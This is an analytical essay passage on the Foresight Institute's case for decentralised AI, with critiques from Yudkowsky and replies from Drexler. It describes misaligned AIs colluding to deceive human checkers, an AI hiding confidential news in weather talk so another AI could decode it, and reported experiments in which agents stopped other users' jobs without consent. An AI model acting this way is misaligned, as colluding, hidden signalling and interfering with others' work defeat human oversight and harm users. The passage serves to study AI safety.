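Foresight defends its optimism as a method, arguing that people who hear only about catastrophes know what to avoid but have nothing to work towards. Its Existential Hope programme takes its name from a term that the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed in 2015 for the chance of something extremely good happening.

The reception of *Engines of Creation* suggests that it is hard to convey both the benefits and the risks of a technology. Joy recalled that the book's picture of future abundance calmed him and made him feel less pressed to solve present problems. Ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. Drexler says he included a worst case because he feared that people would be too taken with the benefits to consider the risks, but swarms of runaway machines came to dominate the wider public's idea of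 nanotechnology. He still thinks it would have been irresponsible to leave the risks out, so the charge of careless optimism fits him poorly.

A newer answer to the charge comes from outside Foresight. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. His examples include air filtering, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. He distinguishes this programme from effective accelerationism (e/acc), which favours faster technology in general. He argues that even a decentralised e/acc has no answer to a world where attack is easier than defence, which would face a constant risk of catastrophe or of a protector who takes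 permanent control. Allison Duettmann has presented *Gaming the Future* as an in-depth treatment of many d/acc themes and as background to Foresight's AI grants.

Buterin also responds to the objection he found most compelling, that powerful AI may arrive before defences are ready. He would start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. An enthusiast for undirected acceleration would not propose this. Although the halt would be temporary, it is closer to Joy's relinquishment than to Foresight's Guidelines.

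### How libertarian is Foresight?

Much in Foresight's texts supports a libertarian reading. The Foresight Institute summary of *Gaming the Future* defends voluntary cooperation. It argues that because people want different things and usually agree only to what they expect to benefit from, voluntary dealings should tend to make some people better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. It credits prices, property and contracts with much of civilisation's progress, says that cryptocurrency "grants monetary sovereignty", and warns against "statist solutions". Mark Miller's interest in markets dates back to at least 1988, when he and Drexler published papers on "agoric" computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would buy and sell processor time and storage from one another. A program with an urgent job would bid more, and prices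 would show where capacity was short.

The texts are less doctrinaire than those phrases suggest. The full warning is about solutions that centralise the capacity for violence "without checks and balances", and many people who are not libertarians would accept that warning. The authors call voluntary cooperation a heuristic that does not bring about cooperation by itself. They say it is "extraordinarily difficult" to design ways for large numbers of people to find each other, bargain and enforce a deal. They also accept that a free society needs defending, and admit that the decentralised defences they favour are "hard to envision". They thank David Friedman, an anarchist economist, but also Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, who have argued for more democratic and collective uses of technology.

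Foresight's requests to government do not fit the label well either. In 2003, Peterson asked Congress for a well-funded research project under close international monitoring, along with arms control, and wanted to discourage patents on basic molecular parts. Foresight has also helped write formal international standards since 2005, according to its *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*.

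The principle of consent doesn't protect people outside the deal. Two parties who trade freely can each expect to gain, but others may bear the risk, and with dangerous technology that may mean everyone. David Forrest, the engineer who defended Foresight against *Scientific American*, acknowledged this problem in a paper on Foresight's own website, which Joy quoted against the optimists. Forrest considered making developers pay for any harm they caused, as an alternative to regulation. But no developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop the technology. Insurance has the same limit. Jacobstein also recognised the problem, and suggested that the difference between risks people choose and risks others impose on them might justify public oversight.

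That objection would hold whatever the politics of the person who made it, and the truth of Foresight's claims doesn't depend on politics either. Jacobstein's view of the state has no effect on whether some developers would evade a ban on nanotechnology. His politics and Foresight's matter more where the evidence is thin and they would especially welcome one answer. The clearest example is the claim that professional norms work at least as well as law. It rests largely on one precedent from biology, and a government agency wrote the rules in that case.

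## Doubts about decentralized AI as a path to safety

Foresight's preference for dispersed power matters most in AI, where the institute treats it as a question of human survival. Some of its sharpest opponents on this point also fear that AI could destroy humanity but doubt that having more AIs would help.

### The argument of *Gaming the Future*

*Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, starts with a danger that could arise before anyone has built a singleton. If a nuclear-armed country believed that a rival would soon have an AI able to take over the world, it would have a reason to attack while it still could. The chapter calls this first-strike instability. The danger exists even if such an AI is impossible, because the belief alone could start a war.

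If a project survived this period and built its singleton, everything would depend on the singleton's goals, and the authors doubt that anyone could specify the right ones. People have disagreed about values for as long as philosophy has existed. Goals also drift, and a means can become an end. Parental care evolved because it helped offspring survive, but parents care about their children for the children's own sake. The same could happen in an AI, and people would find the change harder to foresee in a mind so unlike their own.

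The authors would therefore limit what any one AI can do instead of looking for perfect goals. They think civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because its institutions combine the knowledge of people who want different things, and they propose to bring AIs into it under similar rules. Their model is the US Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against each other. This makes government slower, but the framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about efficiency.

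Such an arrangement would need very secure computers. Foresight's favourite example is seL4, a small operating-system core that lets a program reach only the parts of the machine it has explicit permission to use. An intruder who takes over one program therefore does not gain control of the rest of the machine. The arrangement would also need many parties to run active shields against physical weapons.

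The authors say that if all this worked, "we need not worry about their goal structure", because an AI that wanted more resources could get them only through voluntary dealings. This assumes that no AI, or group of AIs, could gain by force or fraud, which is most of what a safety plan has to prove. The authors partly concede this, saying that voluntary dealing could break down if one party grew so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger.

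Their point about first strikes is a strong argument against a secret or national race for dominance, but a weaker one against a joint project agreed to by the nuclear powers, since none of them would have to fear being shut out. It also applies to a multipolar world, where any state or company that pulled well ahead would cause the same alarm. The balance would have to hold for as long as the technology kept advancing.

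### What Duettmann adds

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann lists risks on both sides. A multipolar world might face the spread of weapons, repeated takeover attempts, and multipolar traps, in which each party's pursuit of its own interest leaves them all worse off. The United States might also lose a lead it could have used to secure Enlightenment values around the world.

A unipolar world might make one set of values permanent, stifle innovation, and favour the most ruthless people competing to control it. It would also give attackers a single target. Duettmann also expects one organisation to test its AI for deception less thoroughly than many developers and outsiders would together.

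Her list shows that multipolar paths deserve more study, but it does not support a stronger conclusion because she does not estimate how likely or how bad each risk is. Her historical argument that unipolar government tends towards totalitarianism also rests on indirect evidence. No government has ever ruled the whole world, so the evidence comes from dictatorships that had rivals abroad.

Duettmann lists factors that make each world more likely. Concentrated computing power favours a few large developers, while open models and more efficient hardware favour many. Developers in more than one country now have strong models. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had single AI agents run the bookings of a simulated clinic. When patients gave all their information in one call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with 97% of urgent cases, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max with 92% and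 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 83%. One task cannot rank the companies, but these scores do not suggest that any of them is far ahead. A few companies with comparable models are still far from Foresight's ideal, in which every party is only a small part of the whole.

### Would the AIs side with each other?

Checks and balances fail if the parties meant to check each other collude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since about 2001, thinks AIs would normally do so. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) discusses multipolar schemes in general, not Foresight. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. They could reason reliably about each other's code, and so about whether a promise would be kept. Humans could not, so he expects the twenty to cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out.

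In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer does not need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves a dangerous design, and if the checker can verify the commitment, both gain by deceiving the humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* discusses the same worry for a world where no laboratory has a significant lead.

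This exposes a weakness in the comparison with the US Constitution. Politicians find it hard to conspire on a large scale, partly because they cannot read each other's minds or bind themselves to a secret bargain. Foresight Institute itself describes an experiment in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the hidden message. Foresight also warns that AIs might end up "out-cooperating humans" because they can make firmer commitments, but it offers little to prevent this beyond a call for better tools.

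Some of Foresight's recommendations could make collusion between AIs worse. Foresight is interested in open-source agents that can inspect each other's code and predict each other's actions. Research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that such agents might cooperate where people would not. Duettmann hopes that personal AIs will find and negotiate deals for their owners and make commitments that others can check, which might free people from some multipolar traps. But in Yudkowsky's collusion scenario, AIs rely on the same ability to verify each other's promises.

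Foresight can answer that people would take part through their own agents, so they would not need to read the code themselves. This is a good reply if the agents are loyal, but an agent with hidden goals could bargain for itself. Foresight therefore still has to solve a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people want. This version is probably easier, since making an AI serve one person in limited dealings is less demanding than choosing the values of a world ruler.

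### Drexler's case against collusion

Drexler (2019) gives a more detailed answer in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks, such as translating a text or designing a component. Some of them would develop new services. Together, the systems could do almost anything, but nobody would need to build a single agent with broad, lasting goals of its own.

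He thinks operators could prevent collusion in such a collection. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 essay, he quotes his earlier argument that collusion becomes harder as the parties become more diverse and adversarial, and that adding more parties can make it harder still. Some systems would compete to propose solutions, and others to find flaws in them. The critics would have no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not return past favours. In Yudkowsky's example, the designer would face several critics with different training, and a secret bargain would have to satisfy them all.

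Drexler's conditions are plausible for a laboratory that controls what each system sees and remembers. They are much harder to meet in the economy Foresight imagines, where millions of people own agents with memories, reputations and long-term contracts. Those features let strangers trade honestly, but they could also help AIs collude. Yudkowsky's argument is also limited, because he says the bargain in his example is beyond AIs of human-level intelligence. There may be a period when AIs are very useful but cannot yet collude in this way, though any lasting defence would have to be ready before that period ended.

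AI has also developed differently from what Drexler's report described. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In his own update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler replied that general models can still fill specialised roles, and that training and prompting can make them differ from one another. But he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that their development "seems likely".

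### Consent between unequals

Even without collusion, it is unclear what "voluntary" would mean between people and much more capable AIs. If AIs owned most of the world's land and energy, a person who had to accept their terms or go hungry would have consented only formally. Someone also has to decide what counts as interference, and the stronger party would have more say in that decision.

The Foresight Institute replies that people could remain worth trading with. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything can specialise in what they do least badly, and both sides gain from the exchange. The economics is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one will prefer trade to theft. The chapter blames "atrocities" against animals on the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. Humans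 cooperate very well with each other, but that has not protected animals. The chapter answers that people, unlike animals, have a chance to set the rules in advance because they are building the AIs.

### One AI or five

A comment under *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that having more AIs raises both the chance of getting a good one and the chance of getting a bad one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five equally powerful AIs each independently have an 80% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

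The relevant figure depends on whether defence beats attack. Five AIs are far safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect everyone, but far more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can destroy everyone. In the last column of the table, there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes all five misaligned, while each AI's own chance of being aligned stays at 80%.

| Chance of a safe outcome (illustration) | One AI | Five independent AIs | Five AIs that may share a flaw |
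|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned AI is enough to protect everyone | 80% | 99.97% | 90% |
| The larger group wins | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| One misaligned AI is enough to destroy everyone | 80% | 33% | 50% |

If only the top and bottom rows were possible, five independent AIs would be the better choice when the top row had at least a 70% chance of being true. The number of AIs matters less if they share flaws, and five AIs that always succeed or fail together are exactly as safe as one. The calculations also leave out misuse by owners. Foresight would object to the first column because an AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant is not safe for anyone else.

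AIs built on the same model may well share flaws. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested nine agents that each had to send a job to one of two services. In one version of the test, after the agents saw a record of a success at the first service, all nine copies of Anthropic's Haiku model chose it in all 24 runs. That service could complete only six jobs, and the other received none. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed by switching. The test measured coordination, not loyalty, but it shows that a group may get little protection from having nine members if they all make the same judgement.

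### Proliferation and the cost of shields

The question of whether defence can beat attack is hardest to answer for weapons that small groups might build. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, an earlier chapter of *Gaming the Future*, calls this danger "small kills all", meaning that ever fewer people can cause ever greater destruction. The book proposes active shields, in which sensors would collect encrypted data about dangerous technologies and automated systems would act to stop an attack. If one part of the shield went rogue, the others would combine against it.

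The authors acknowledge that finding a biological or molecular weapon in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment might take "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". They say people should be "aghast" at this and should resist it if they can. Decentralisation would not remove the surveillance, though it might stop any one party from controlling it. That would be a considerable benefit, but nobody knows how to build such a system.

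Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for such a balance of power, and Foresight Institute draws mixed lessons from them. In the chapter, it notes that rival nuclear states have so far avoided using the weapons against each other, and suggests that a threatened world government might be less restrained. But it also credits humanity's survival to remarkable individuals and luck. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer Stanislav Petrov ignored the warning. If many more parties held comparable power, the world would need such luck more often.

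This argument for decentralized AI also puts a world ruler in the same class as human extinction too readily. It counts a single global regime as an existential risk in itself, and a permanent one might destroy most of what people value about the future. But people can live under a dictator, and their descendants might one day be free. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse could reasonably accept a higher risk of tyranny to avoid it. Foresight's best reply is that a world government might also cause extinction, because its failure would bring everyone down with it. The choice then depends on probabilities for which nobody has good estimates.

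### What experiments with groups of agents show

In late 2026, two teams of researchers measured what happens when several AI agents do work that one agent could do alone. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

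Larger teams often did less. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The researchers did not show that the interference caused the better scores, but the pattern raises doubts about Foresight's expectation that consent makes groups work better.

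Other results support Foresight's case. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent not to brush off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. These rules raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In a setting where assistants placed group orders, a software check stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. Good rules can therefore do some of the work of a central planner, as *Gaming the Future* argues.

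Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked at safety more directly in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but had made it impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap was only 3 points.

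Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the whole system or to fix the harm they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was a written safety specification and one agent with the authority to fix anything.

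The failure of mutual review is evidence against the idea that adding watchers automatically makes a system safer. It is weaker evidence against Foresight's full proposal, in which the watchers have different owners and conflicting interests. Srinivasan and colleagues used copies of one model that shared a goal. Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents different users, but their single agent was trying to serve everyone, and Foresight's main objection to a singleton is that nobody can count on it to do so.

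Neither study tested whether rival AIs would resist a takeover or join one. They are better evidence about how a world with many agents would run day to day. The remedies in the studies depended on someone setting rules or putting an agent in charge. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may not have a team lead available, and much of a decentralised AI economy would arise that way.
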